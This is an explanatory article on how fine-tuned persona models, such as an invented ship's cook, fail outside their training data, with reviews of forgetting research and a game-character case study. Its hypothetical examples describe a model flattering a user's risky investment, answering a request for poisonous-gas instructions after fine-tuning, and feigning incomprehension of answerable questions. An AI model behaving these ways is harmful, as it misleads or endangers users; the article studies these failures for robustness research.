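# Out-of-domain robustness of fine-tuned persona models

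## What a persona model is and how it can fail outside its training data

A persona model is a language model fine-tuned to speak as a particular character or with a particular set of traits. Game studios use persona models for non-player characters, and other firms use them for tutors, companions and branded assistants. The fine-tuning data, which may be a few thousand conversations about a character's life, usually covers only a small part of what users later ask. Out-of-domain robustness is the degree to which the model keeps behaving as its developers intend when users' questions don't resemble that data.

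Users of a large public service will ask persona models about much more than the training data covers, because no developer can write examples for everything they will ask. Character.AI, a service where people create characters and talk to them, had more than 25 million monthly users and 18 million characters, according to a May 2025 count cited in *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026).

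### From predicting text to playing a part

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a reply of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 has a probability of 0.1. The model's weights, often billions of numbers, determine these probabilities. Fine-tuning changes the weights by further training.

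A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. Predicting an argument on a web forum requires some model of the people arguing, including their aims, temper and writing style. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) therefore compares a pre-trained model to an author with a large cast of characters, and calls the simulated characters personas. Developers next train the model on dialogues between a user and a helpful AI character, the Assistant. Most persona projects begin after that stage, so the starting model (the model before persona fine-tuning) usually follows instructions already and has a character of its own. If a studio fine-tunes it to play a ship's cook and it falls out of that persona, it may well respond as the Assistant instead.

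A written instruction, or prompt, can also assign a persona without changing the model's weights. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert judges that prompting gets "shockingly far" but is not stable, which is one reason to train the persona into the model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to reproduce example replies. Each example pairs a question x with a reply y, often alongside a description C of the character. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximize the sum of log P(y | x, C; θ) over all examples, which raises the probability of the example replies. The sum covers only the questions in the examples, so any change in the model's replies to other questions is a side effect.

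SFT copies the content of a reply as well as its voice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCharacter*, made training data by having a language model answer ordinary questions in the voices of synthetic characters, either by rewriting an existing answer or by writing a new one. One question was whether brain cells can travel long distances. In the rewritten reply, the character explains that brain cells do migrate and keeps the original answer's references, but in the new reply the same character denies that neurons migrate far. SFT would train a model equally towards either reply.

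In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes replies, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This is called on-policy training because the model learns from its own replies, whereas SFT usually uses replies written by people or another model.

Nobody has a simple rule for scoring a character's voice, so developers often collect pairs of replies and record which one people, or another model, prefer. In RL from human feedback they first fit a reward model to these preferences and then train against its scores. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, warns that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the outcome. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the algebra. Let π₀ be a fixed reference model, typically the model before preference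 training. If the aim is a high reward r without straying far from π₀, the best possible model is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where β sets how strongly the reference holds the model back and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z(x). The last term depends on the question alone, so it cancels when one compares two replies to the same question. What remains is a loss that needs only the preferred reply y⁺ and the rejected reply y⁻:

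loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the reference gives both replies a probability of 0.01, and training moves the preferred one to 0.02 and the rejected one to 0.005. With β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. The original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), left open how well a model trained this way generalizes beyond its training distribution, compared with one trained on an explicit reward.

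All of these methods can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the number of values to train. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the technique, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. The model then computes with W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million values, a rank-16 correction has 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many. Freezing the original weights does not by itself protect old skills, because the model uses the sum to produce its replies. A developer can, however, remove the correction to get the starting model back.

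### Measuring how far a model has moved

"Straying far from the reference" has a standard measure, the KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution over replies lies from another. For distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y)/Q(y) ).

For example, a question might have only two possible replies, to answer or to decline. The starting model answers with probability 0.9 and declines with probability 0.1, while the fine-tuned persona model does each with probability 0.5. The divergence of the persona model from the starting model is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical. The order of the models matters, and swapping them gives about 0.37.

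For persona models, this figure needs careful interpretation. A KL penalty in RL, like the reference term in DPO, acts on the questions in the training set, so a model can stay close to its starting model on questions about stew and drift far from it on arithmetic. A value of 0.51 also doesn't indicate damage, because it would be the same whether or not the builders wanted the extra refusals.

### Three things called a persona

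*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that researchers use the word "persona" loosely, and defines it as the traits, values, style and other characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone with a single persona can still behave differently across situations. For example, a person may write formally at work and casually to friends, so predicting their tone requires knowing both the persona and the situation.

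Some persona models play a fictional or historical character, with a biography, a period and limits on what the character could know. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this a character persona and distinguishes it from demographic personas ("You are a mathematician") and profiles built on one user's data. For example, the Beethoven in Character-LLM (2023) should not understand a question about the programming language Python.

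An assistant's personality, by contrast, is a manner and a set of values added to full competence. A sarcastic assistant can still know Python, because it has no backstory that would rule this out. Lambert calls training such traits into the weights "character training", and Open Character Training (2025) is a public version of it.

In the narrowest usage, a persona is a single behavioural trait, such as flattering users or making up facts. Anthropic gives both examples in its account of persona vectors, which are patterns of activity inside a model that control its traits. Developers often don't intend the trait. For example, training a model on a set of replies for some other purpose can also make it flatter users.

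### What "out-of-domain" is relative to

An input is in-domain if it resembles the fine-tuning data in a stated respect, and out-of-domain if it differs in that respect. The same question can therefore be in-domain for one model and out-of-domain for another. The question about brain cells would be far outside the data of a model trained on galley talk, but well inside the data of *OpenCharacter*, in which characters answer general questions.

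Five axes cover most of what goes wrong:

- Topic: the examples concern food and the user asks about tax.
- Language: the examples are in English and the user writes in Korean.
- Format: the examples are chat and the user wants an email, or the game's software needs a command in a fixed notation.
- Role: the model must play a character, or address a kind of person, absent from the examples.
- Point in a story: the examples come from one stretch of the plot and the conversation takes place in another.

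A question can differ from the training data in several ways at once, so if a test changes language and topic together, researchers cannot tell which change made the model perform worse.

Li, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, formalize part of this problem. They split the model's input into the user's persona, the character and the dialogue so far, and use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, to measure how far each part's distribution shifts between training and test. In their benchmark, users speak English in training and German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean in the test. Characters are real people in training and fictional in the test, and dialogues lengthen from four turns to eight. But the longer dialogues recombine training material, so none of the three shifts covers a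 question on a wholly new topic.

Out-of-domain scores from two papers can measure different things. *OpenCharacter* uses "out-of-domain role-playing" to mean only playing characters that do not appear in training. Under that definition, a cook who appears in the training data would still count as in-domain when asked for a legal opinion in Korean.

### Five failures of a ship's cook

The following example of these failures, including the model's replies, is invented. A studio fine-tunes a model to play Marta Quill, the cook on a merchant ship in a game set in 1740. The training set holds 3,000 short English exchanges about food, weather and the crew, all set before the mutiny that ends the story. In many of them, Marta praises the player's cooking. Five players then ask her about other subjects.

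Suppose a user asks Marta how much beef she needs for twenty men if twelve men need nine pounds. She confidently says twelve pounds and adds a good joke about the bosun, but the correct answer is fifteen. If the starting model reliably got such sums right, it lost that skill during fine-tuning. Without the starting model's answers for comparison, we can't tell whether the skill was lost or never there. Researchers call the loss of earlier skills during training on new data catastrophic forgetting, and Chen and colleagues list it as a risk of building characters by further pre-training on raw text.

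A second player asks Marta in Spanish what is for dinner. The reply explains that an AI does not eat and offers five healthy recipes. It may be true and useful, but it has dropped the character. Researchers often detect this with a model judge, a language model used to score another model's replies. The judge in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) sorts replies into three classes: full role-play, in which the model never mentions being an AI; partial role-play, in which it admits to being one but keeps some of the role's attributes; and no role-play. The recipe reply belongs in the last class. If it had admitted to being an AI but kept Marta's sailor-like swearing, it would count as partial role-play.

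A character hallucination is a reply that does not fit the character's identity or what the character could know. If a user asks who will lead the mutiny and Marta names the bosun, she is right about the plot, but she could not know this at that point in the story. A character hallucination can therefore be accurate, unlike ordinary hallucination, in which a model makes things up. *Knowledge Filters* (Xing, 2024), written for the game-character company Inworld, attributes the problem, from a vendor's perspective, to language models giving game characters a breadth of knowledge that may not fit them. One remedy is protective training, which adds example scenes in which the character fails to understand, or declines, questions beyond her knowledge. The obvious risk is that Marta will also claim not to understand questions she should be able to answer, such as those about the beef.

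The fourth player asks which household products to mix to make a poisonous gas. The starting model would have refused, but after fine-tuning on 3,000 examples in which Marta readily gives out recipes, the model gives the instructions. If her sea-talk is flawless, a judge that scores only fidelity to the character would give the reply full marks even though the instructions are dangerous.

Finally, a player proposes to put all his savings into one company's shares, and Marta calls it the shrewdest plan she has heard in any port. This is trait spread, in which a trait trained on one topic appears in replies on other topics. Marks and colleagues propose that this happens because training on a reply makes the model more like the sort of character who would give it. A character who praises every stew is more likely to be a flatterer in general than an honest person who loves stew. They are unsure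 how complete their account of AI assistants is. The studio relies on another kind of spread, because it wants Marta's salty voice to reach topics that its writers never covered.

### Robust at doing what?

Suppose a sixth player asks Marta for a Python function that calculates shipping costs. The studio has to decide how Marta should respond to such a request before anyone can grade her reply.

A museum chatbot playing a historical figure should fairly clearly stay in its period. OpenAI's *Collaborating with The Met to Awaken “Sleeping Beauties” with AI* describes a chat character based on Natalie Potter, a New York socialite whose 1931 wedding dress was on show. The chatbot was meant to give replies true to her character and period, with the same safety mechanisms as ChatGPT. Harder (2024), in *Hedy Lamarr Chatbot*, places the actress and inventor in a Hollywood café in 1951 and has her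 avoid modern terms and later events. Both projects steer an existing model with written instructions, but the target would be the same for a fine-tuned model, and a programming question should baffle such a character. Game makers can want much the same behavior. The product in Inworld's *Introducing Fourth Wall* is meant to keep characters inside their world whatever players try.

A branded assistant that claimed to be baffled by a coding request would be broken. According to OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT's selectable personalities, the choice of personality changes how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. In one of its examples, a user who selects the Friendly personality and asks for a shipping-cost function should get clear, working code without the usual chattiness. In the page's sample replies, the personality shows in the sentence that introduces the code. The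 Cynical personality, for instance, offers a maze game "so simple it makes Pac-Man look like an epic RPG". The target behavior therefore differs between parts of a single reply.

| Product | Scaling a recipe | A Python function | Making a poisonous gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum character, 1931 | Right answer, in period voice | Bafflement | Refusal |
| Ship's cook in a game | Right answer, in character | Bafflement, then back to the ship | Refusal |
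| Branded assistant | Right answer, in its own voice | Working code, with the voice kept outside it | Refusal |

The table shows one reasonable set of choices, and a studio could make others. It might want Marta to break character entirely when a player asks about poison, or to refuse as a cook would.

The score depends on which target the builders choose. If a model claims not to understand 90 of 100 programming questions and answers the other ten correctly, the same replies score 90 percent for a museum character and 10 percent for an assistant. Builders therefore have to write down, before they test, what the reply to each kind of question should contain, whose voice it should have, and when the model should break character. Comparisons mean little without this. If Marta meets her written target on 95 of 100 questions about the galley, but on only 60 of 100 questions in Spanish about the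 same subjects, the studio has a loss of 35 percentage points to explain and knows that it occurs when the language changes.

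## Why narrow training erases other skills: the experiments on forgetting

SFT on Marta Quill's 3,000 exchanges can change the model's answers about arithmetic, tax and Python, because the same weights produce those answers as well as the persona's, and the loss has no term for them.

### What the loss leaves open

A model with only two weights, a and b, can show how narrow training erases other skills. Suppose it outputs a + b for galley questions and a for arithmetic questions, and both weights start at 1. The right arithmetic answer is 1, so the model starts out correct on arithmetic. The new training data contains only galley questions, whose right answer is 4. Any pair of weights that adds up to 4 brings the training loss to zero, and the pair (1, 3) would also leave arithmetic intact. But gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its effect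 on the error. Both weights affect the galley answer equally, so they move equally and stop at (2, 2). The training loss is then zero, but the model's arithmetic answer is 2 instead of 1.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, produced the same effect in a real but very small language model. They trained it on four tasks in turn: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

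A large model has many more weights than a small one, so it can fit the same examples in many more ways. How much it forgets depends on which of these solutions training happens to reach.

### The same new skill at different prices

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the models that SFT and RL produce. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model with about 3 billion weights, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. SFT and RL used the same prompts. In RL, a correct result earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, with no KL penalty. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, stronger models wrote the example replies.

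The researchers trained dozens of models at different settings and compared the best trade-offs RL and SFT could reach between learning a new skill and keeping old ones. They measured old skills with six benchmarks covering abilities such as common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and coding, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers. RL improved the new skill while the old scores hardly changed. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop in other skills. On chemistry, SFT showed the same trade-off in models of 7 and 14 billion weights.

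To find out what determines how much a model forgets, the researchers used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. Its new task was to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different behaviors were fully correct, much as many replies can suit a character. The network had earlier learned to recognize items of clothing too, and its accuracy on clothing showed how much it forgot. The KL divergence between the starting and trained networks, measured on the digit task, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 percent.

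This would help a studio, which could measure KL on Marta's own dialogue without listing every skill she might lose. But it is a pattern observed across training runs, and Shenfeld and colleagues do not explain how changing a model's behavior on one task damages its performance on another.

One experiment tested the idea directly by using SFT to train a network on labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the starting network's own guesses for each digit. This network forgot even less than one trained with RL, and SFT on the output of an RL-trained network matched RL. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on what the model learns to say than on the algorithm that teaches it. RL trains on the model's own replies and also makes wrong ones less likely, and an experiment on the chemistry questions separated these two features. Methods that used the model's own replies kept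 more old skills, whether or not they learned from mistakes.

### Why a model's own replies move it less

Suppose a question has four possible replies, of which the second and fourth are correct. Two trained models always answer correctly, but they do it differently:

| Reply | Correct? | Starting model | Reweighted model | Copying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Yes | 0.30 | 0.857 | 0 |
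| Third | No | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | Yes | 0.05 | 0.143 | 1 |

The reweighted model drops the wrong replies and keeps the correct ones in their original six-to-one ratio. The copying model learned from a writer who always chose the fourth reply.

The divergence of a trained model from the starting model is KL(trained‖start). For the reweighted model, both correct replies have grown by the same factor, 1/0.35, so the divergence is ln(1/0.35), or about 1.05 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). For the copying model it is ln(1/0.05), about 3.00 nats. No model that is always correct can come closer than 1.05, because for any such model q

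KL(q‖start) = ln(1/0.35) + KL(q‖reweighted),

and the last term is zero only if q is the reweighted model. For the copying model that term is ln 7, or 1.95, which is the whole difference.

RL tends towards the reweighted model because it samples replies from the model being trained and reinforces the correct ones. At the start, the model produces the second reply six times as often as the fourth, so the second receives more reinforcement. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges on the always-correct model closest to the original. Their proof assumes idealized conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. SFT trains the model to match the example replies, even if that moves it far from the original.

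The proof uses KL(trained‖start), but the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments was KL(start‖trained), which weights each reply by how often the starting model gave it. In the example, KL(start‖trained) is infinite for both trained models because each gives zero probability to replies that the starting model often gave. Real models never reach exactly zero. If both models keep a probability of 0.01 for every reply they have dropped, KL(start‖trained) is about 2.0 for the reweighted model and 3.2 for the copying model, so the ranking stays the same. The choice of direction also made little difference in the digit experiment, where KL(trained‖start) had an R² of 0.93 and KL(start‖trained) had an R² of 0.96.

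The 0.35 in the example is the starting model's chance of answering correctly. In persona training, the starting chance of success may be much lower. If the starting model would speak in Marta's voice once in 1,000 replies, even the closest model that always does so is ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, away from it. RL would also have very little to reinforce at first, and it would need a way to score the voice, whereas software could check the answers in these experiments. One alternative is on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own replies and a teacher model guides it token by token. The game-character system KuaiRP uses this approach.

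### How well KL predicts the damage

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with different tasks in *Retaining by Doing*, and RL again preserved other skills better than SFT. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, then tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, including harder mathematics and two safety benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT on general knowledge raised the target score by 11.1 points and lowered the other scores by an average of 38.5 points. RL raised the target score by 14.6 points and left the others almost unchanged.

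SFT also harmed ordinary conversation, which should worry anyone building a character. Before training, the same Llama model's chat replies beat GPT-4's in 41.6 percent of comparisons. After SFT on Countdown they won 0.0 percent, and after RL they won 42.0 percent.

Chen and colleagues found weaker evidence that KL predicts forgetting. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL(start‖trained) and the points lost was only 0.52, so a straight line explains 27 percent of the variation (0.52 squared). The figure in *RL's Razor* was 71 percent, but it came from a curve, which can fit more closely than a line.

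Pooling the tasks may be part of the reason. After SFT, the smallest Llama model had a KL of 48 and lost 28.9 points on general knowledge, while on Countdown it had a KL of 1,255 and lost 24.2 points. Even within one task, a lower KL can accompany a larger loss. When the same model learned general knowledge from correct replies it had written before training, its KL was lower, at 39, but its loss was higher, at 34.6 points. KL did distinguish SFT from RL, which had values of 4 on general knowledge and 71 on Countdown. A studio could reasonably use KL to flag a training run that has moved the model unusually far, but not to predict how many points Marta will lose.

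The self-written replies came from the model as it was before training, so they stopped being on-policy as its weights changed. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write new replies before each pass through the data, SFT reached its target accuracy with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than generating new replies at every step, as RL does.

RL may stop protecting old skills when the new behavior is very unlike the old. In a simulation by the same team, one bell curve represented old knowledge and another represented the new task. RL left the old curve largely intact when the new target was near the model's starting point, but began to erode it as the team moved the target farther away. A simulation with two bell curves is weak evidence about language models, but a pirate's or a cook's voice could be a similarly distant target.

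### Smaller steps

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size sets how many examples go into each step. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that poor choices of these two settings explain much of the forgetting that other researchers attribute to SFT itself. They reran four experiments from *Retaining by Doing*, then cut the learning rate to a fifth or a tenth and used smaller batches. Each cell in the table gives the change on the new task followed by the average change elsewhere, in percentage points.

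| Model and new task | SFT, higher rate | SFT, lower rate | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instruction following | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instruction following | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

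In the first row of the table, the gentler settings eliminated a 33-point loss and also improved the new skill. Chen and colleagues had found that a low learning rate preserved old skills but left the new one only partly learned. However, they used batches of 64 or 128 examples, while most of the gentler runs in the table used 16, so the model took several times as many steps in the same number of passes through the data.

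Developers usually choose settings by the new-task score alone. Joshi and colleagues instead add the new-task score to the average score on old skills and pick the settings with the highest total. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), this method raised the chemistry score by 34.6 points and lowered the old-skill average by 1.4. Choosing by the chemistry score alone would have added another 2.2 points in chemistry and lowered the old-skill average by another 7.1.

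On-policy training still did somewhat better in these experiments. When trained on questions from the US bar exam, the best SFT setting gained 23.3 points on them but lost 9.9 elsewhere. An on-policy method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that can see the example reply, gained 26.7 and lost 5.4.

These results also conflict with *RL's Razor*, and neither paper resolves the conflict. Shenfeld and colleagues tried learning rates and batch sizes as low as those that worked in the first row of the table, and they took their chemistry questions from the same collection. They still found a steep trade-off for SFT, including at 7 billion weights. The two teams may have used different example replies, which could matter a great deal if distance from the starting model drives forgetting.

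At the highest learning rate, scores fell by roughly 20 to 49 points on tests that require the model to write an answer, compared with 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. A studio that checks Marta's arithmetic with multiple-choice questions could therefore miss most of the damage.

### A loss of 33 points

Models that people download can fare much worse than the carefully tuned ones. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with their starting models. Sixteen were popular mathematics and coding models from the public repository Hugging Face, and the team trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals. Scores on general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

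That average covers eleven scores, and two of them, both from the nutrition models, fell by more than 75 points. Without these two, the average loss is 23.7 points. Training settings could explain part of this loss, because the mathematics and coding models might well have kept more of their other skills if their developers had tuned them for retention.

High learning rates don't easily explain the forgetting in the nutrition models. Tang and colleagues trained these at a learning rate of 0.00001, the same low rate that removed the 33-point loss in the Llama experiment. The prompt included instructions to flag irrelevant input and to answer in the user's language. The starting models recognized 98.8 percent of requests unrelated to food, and the fine-tuned models recognized 22.6 percent. One fine-tuned model answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. When the meal description was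 in another language, the share of answers in that language fell from 77.3 to 1.9 percent after fine-tuning.

Other training settings were harsher for the nutrition models, which made ten passes through 40,000 English meal descriptions, while the Llama models made two passes through their data. The tests also differed. Tang and colleagues put the unrelated requests inside the nutrition prompt used throughout training, whereas the benchmarks in the Llama experiment looked quite unlike the training data. A model could keep its general skills and still fail to use them in a context where training has rewarded only one kind of reply. Retraining the nutrition models with fewer passes, and testing them both inside and outside the nutrition prompt, would help separate these explanations.

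Persona models resemble the nutrition models in this respect. Users normally reach Marta through the same character prompt used in training, so testing the model without that prompt could make her look more capable than she is in the game.

Tang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no further training. The fine-tuned model answers the question first. The starting model then sees the question and that answer, is told to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply. On average, this kept 92.0 percent of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2 percent of the lost general ability, but it did little for safety. In seven models whose refusals had been deliberately removed, it reduced the rate of harmful replies only from 71.1 to 62.3 percent, compared with 17.4 percent for the starting models. If Marta gives out instructions for a poisonous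 gas, the starting model may well repeat them in the final reply.

### Replay

Replay adds the missing terms to the loss. The model trains on the new data and, alongside it, on samples of the kind of text it handled before:

total loss = loss on new data + λ · KL(start‖trained) on replay text,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the model with two weights, a single arithmetic example would be enough, because (1, 3) is the only pair that fits both tasks. Unlike the KL penalty in RL, this one acts on text from outside the new training data.

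Few developers have the data their starting model was trained on, so Marek and colleagues had the model generate a substitute. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, and it produced texts such as the title of a clinical trial, a history of the Cinderella story and some Python code. They then trained the model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with a KL penalty on such samples. This almost eliminated forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty worked equally well on text from another model's training set, but training the model to predict that text instead caused more forgetting than using no replay.

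In the smaller experiments, replay also allowed high learning rates without the usual damage. A low rate gave some protection on its own, but halving the rate roughly doubled the number of training steps. Replay could not help a model that had no spare capacity. A model with 6 million weights, already trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, had to lose some of its English to improve its Spanish. Most of the experiments used models of under 50 million weights, so the Verilog result is the closest to a practical persona project.

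The replay text would also influence where a character's voice appears. Samples written in the Assistant's manner would make the model more likely to answer similar questions that way. If the studio wants Marta to do sums correctly and still sound like a sailor, it needs some replay examples in which she does both.

### Learning rates that follow the loss

A uniformly low learning rate can fail when a model has to learn facts it has never seen, such as those in an invented biography. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* with 200 fictional authors and 20 questions about each. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered 53.5 percent of the test questions correctly. SFT raised this to 83.5 percent but lowered general benchmark scores by an average of 9.6 points. A small learning rate reduced that drop to 1.5 points, but accuracy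 on the author questions reached only 65.8 percent. LoRA reached 82.3 percent but still lowered the benchmark scores by 7.4 points.

Their alternative, called FINCH, changes the rate during training:

learning rate = base rate / √(current loss),

up to a fixed maximum. At a loss of 4 the rate is half what it is at a loss of 1, so the model takes small steps while the material is unfamiliar and larger ones as it learns. The formula comes from a proof that the forgetting in any one step has an upper limit roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss. FINCH keeps that limit constant.

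With FINCH, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3 percent accuracy on the authors task, and its general scores rose by 0.1 points. Llama-3-8B reached 84.3 percent with FINCH and lost 1.2 points on general scores, while with SFT it reached 83.3 percent and lost 9.0 points. However, Prashant and colleagues chose the versions of SFT and the other rival methods by new-task score alone, so SFT tuned for both new-task and general scores might have closed some of the gap. Developers can also limit training to the model's later layers, which researchers have tried as a way to limit trait spread.

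### Repair after training

Sometimes a developer has only the finished model, with its skills already damaged. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave its weights as they are and attach a small side network, about 0.13 percent of the model's size. The side network reads the model's internal activity and adds a correction h_side just before the model computes its output:

h_repaired = h + λ(x) · h_side.

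Here h is the model's own final internal state, and λ(x) is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt x. Training pushes the gate towards 1 on general questions and towards 0 on questions from the fine-tuned domain, where the model should keep its new behavior.

Training a separate repair for every model would take a lot of computation, so another network learns to generate the repairs. It compares the damaged model's activity on 150 general prompts with that of the starting model and produces a side network in one step. The researchers tested it on versions of two starting models that were fine-tuned in domains the generator had not seen. In the main test, the repaired models reached 93.4 percent of the starting models' average general score and kept 99.5 percent of the fine-tuned models' score in their own domains.

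Those domains included classification, question answering and code summarization, where a prompt is clearly either inside or outside the specialty. But a question to Marta about beef for twenty men needs both the starting model's arithmetic and the fine-tuned model's voice. Tang, Hua and colleagues measured a similar difficulty on mathematics problems with formatting rules. Always picking the better of the starting and fine-tuned models' replies would get both the answer and the format right only 27.2 percent of the time. Having the starting model rewrite the fine-tuned model's reply raised this to 30.7 percent.

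## KuaiRP: game characters that lost tool use and regained it

A video game character has to act as well as talk. When a player orders stew from Marta, the model must also send the game's software a command, such as serve("stew"), so a bowl appears on the table. Developers call this tool use, or function calling. Yipeng Wang and colleagues, at the game lab of the Chinese video company Kuaishou, found that teaching a model to play characters badly damaged this ability. Their *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes the problem and a remedy, on-policy distillation.

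The team wanted models that could run on a single consumer graphics card and describe the game's world accurately without looking anything up. They started from Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B, both already trained to follow instructions.

### Fifty prompts and ten kinds of player

The team took 12 characters from a novel and invented 13 more for the same world. Each character had separate prompts for male and female players, making 50 in total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, played the characters. A smaller open model played the users in ten styles, with emojis, sentence fragments and missing punctuation. Just before a user's turn, software gave that model an instruction, such as to change the subject, ask about the world's history, request a tool call or try to break the character. The training dialogues therefore contained some tool use.

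At first every training dialogue had 15 turns, and the model deteriorated in conversations longer than ten turns. The team then used equal numbers of dialogues with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 turns, which kept the total number of turns the same and reduced the deterioration.

With LoRA, the model learned the format and the characters' manner but very little about their world. A higher learning rate helped it learn more facts but made it overfit. The team therefore trained all the weights in two passes at a learning rate of 0.00001.

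After SFT, the model's replies grew longer as a conversation went on, repeated earlier lines and sometimes broke the markup that separates actions from speech. Software can check all of these, so the team used RL with the reward

r = min(r_format, r_length, r_diversity),

where each part is either 0 or 1. A reply earns 1 only if it passes every check. The speech must have between 1 and 100 characters. For diversity, the software compares each sentence with the character's earlier sentences, counts the two-character sequences they share and divides by the number that occur in either. Any result above 0.4 fails. The reward did not cover tool use or knowledge of the world.

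### One call, whatever the player says

The team measured tool use with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that gives a model a request and descriptions of some functions, then checks the calls it writes. They tested knowledge of the game's world separately. The scores for Qwen3-8B, out of 100, were:

| Test | Start | SFT | RL | Distillation, stage 1 | Distillation, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
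| Tool use, overall | 24.83 | 12.53 | 12.55 | 24.83 | 24.78 |
| One function, one call | 75.83 | 71.92 | 71.33 | 75.17 | 74.75 |
| Choosing one of several functions | 95.50 | 94.50 | 96.00 | 95.50 | 95.00 |
| Several calls at once | 93.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.00 | 93.50 |
| Recognizing that no function applies | 79.69 | 8.96 | 9.00 | 81.64 | 81.62 |
| Knowledge of the game's world | 1.90 | 38.10 | 34.29 | 9.52 | 32.86 |

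SFT barely affected the model's ability to write a single correct call, but it destroyed its ability to write several calls or to write none when none was needed, as one would expect if the model always made exactly one call. A Marta with this fault would serve only the stew when a player ordered stew and ale, and she would also serve stew to a player who just said good morning. A studio that tested only single commands would have missed nearly all of this loss.

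According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of a tool that runs the benchmark, three groups of tests each count for 10 percent of the overall score: single requests written for the benchmark, single requests from real users, and recognizing that no function applies. Conversations of several turns count for 30 percent, and web search and memory together count for 40 percent. Qwen3-8B scored 88.33, 80.24 and 79.69 on the first three groups, and a tenth of their sum is 24.83, the same as its overall score. The same calculation gives 12.53 after SFT.

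The other 70 percent of the benchmark therefore contributed nothing to the score. The team probably did not run those tests, though the models may have scored zero on them. *ISE* (2026) reports an overall score of 40.06 for the same starting model on the full benchmark, which makes zeros less likely. The recovery from 12.53 to 24.83 is real, but it concerns isolated requests, and a game character will make most of its tool calls in the middle of a conversation.

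Recovery was incomplete even on isolated requests. On real users' requests that required the model both to choose among functions and to make several calls, the score fell from 83.33 to zero and recovered only to 70.83. There were so few of these requests, however, that the shortfall amounts to about three.

### The damaged model as teacher

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes replies and a teacher model scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares training methods to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. SFT is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner would never reach. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your moves.

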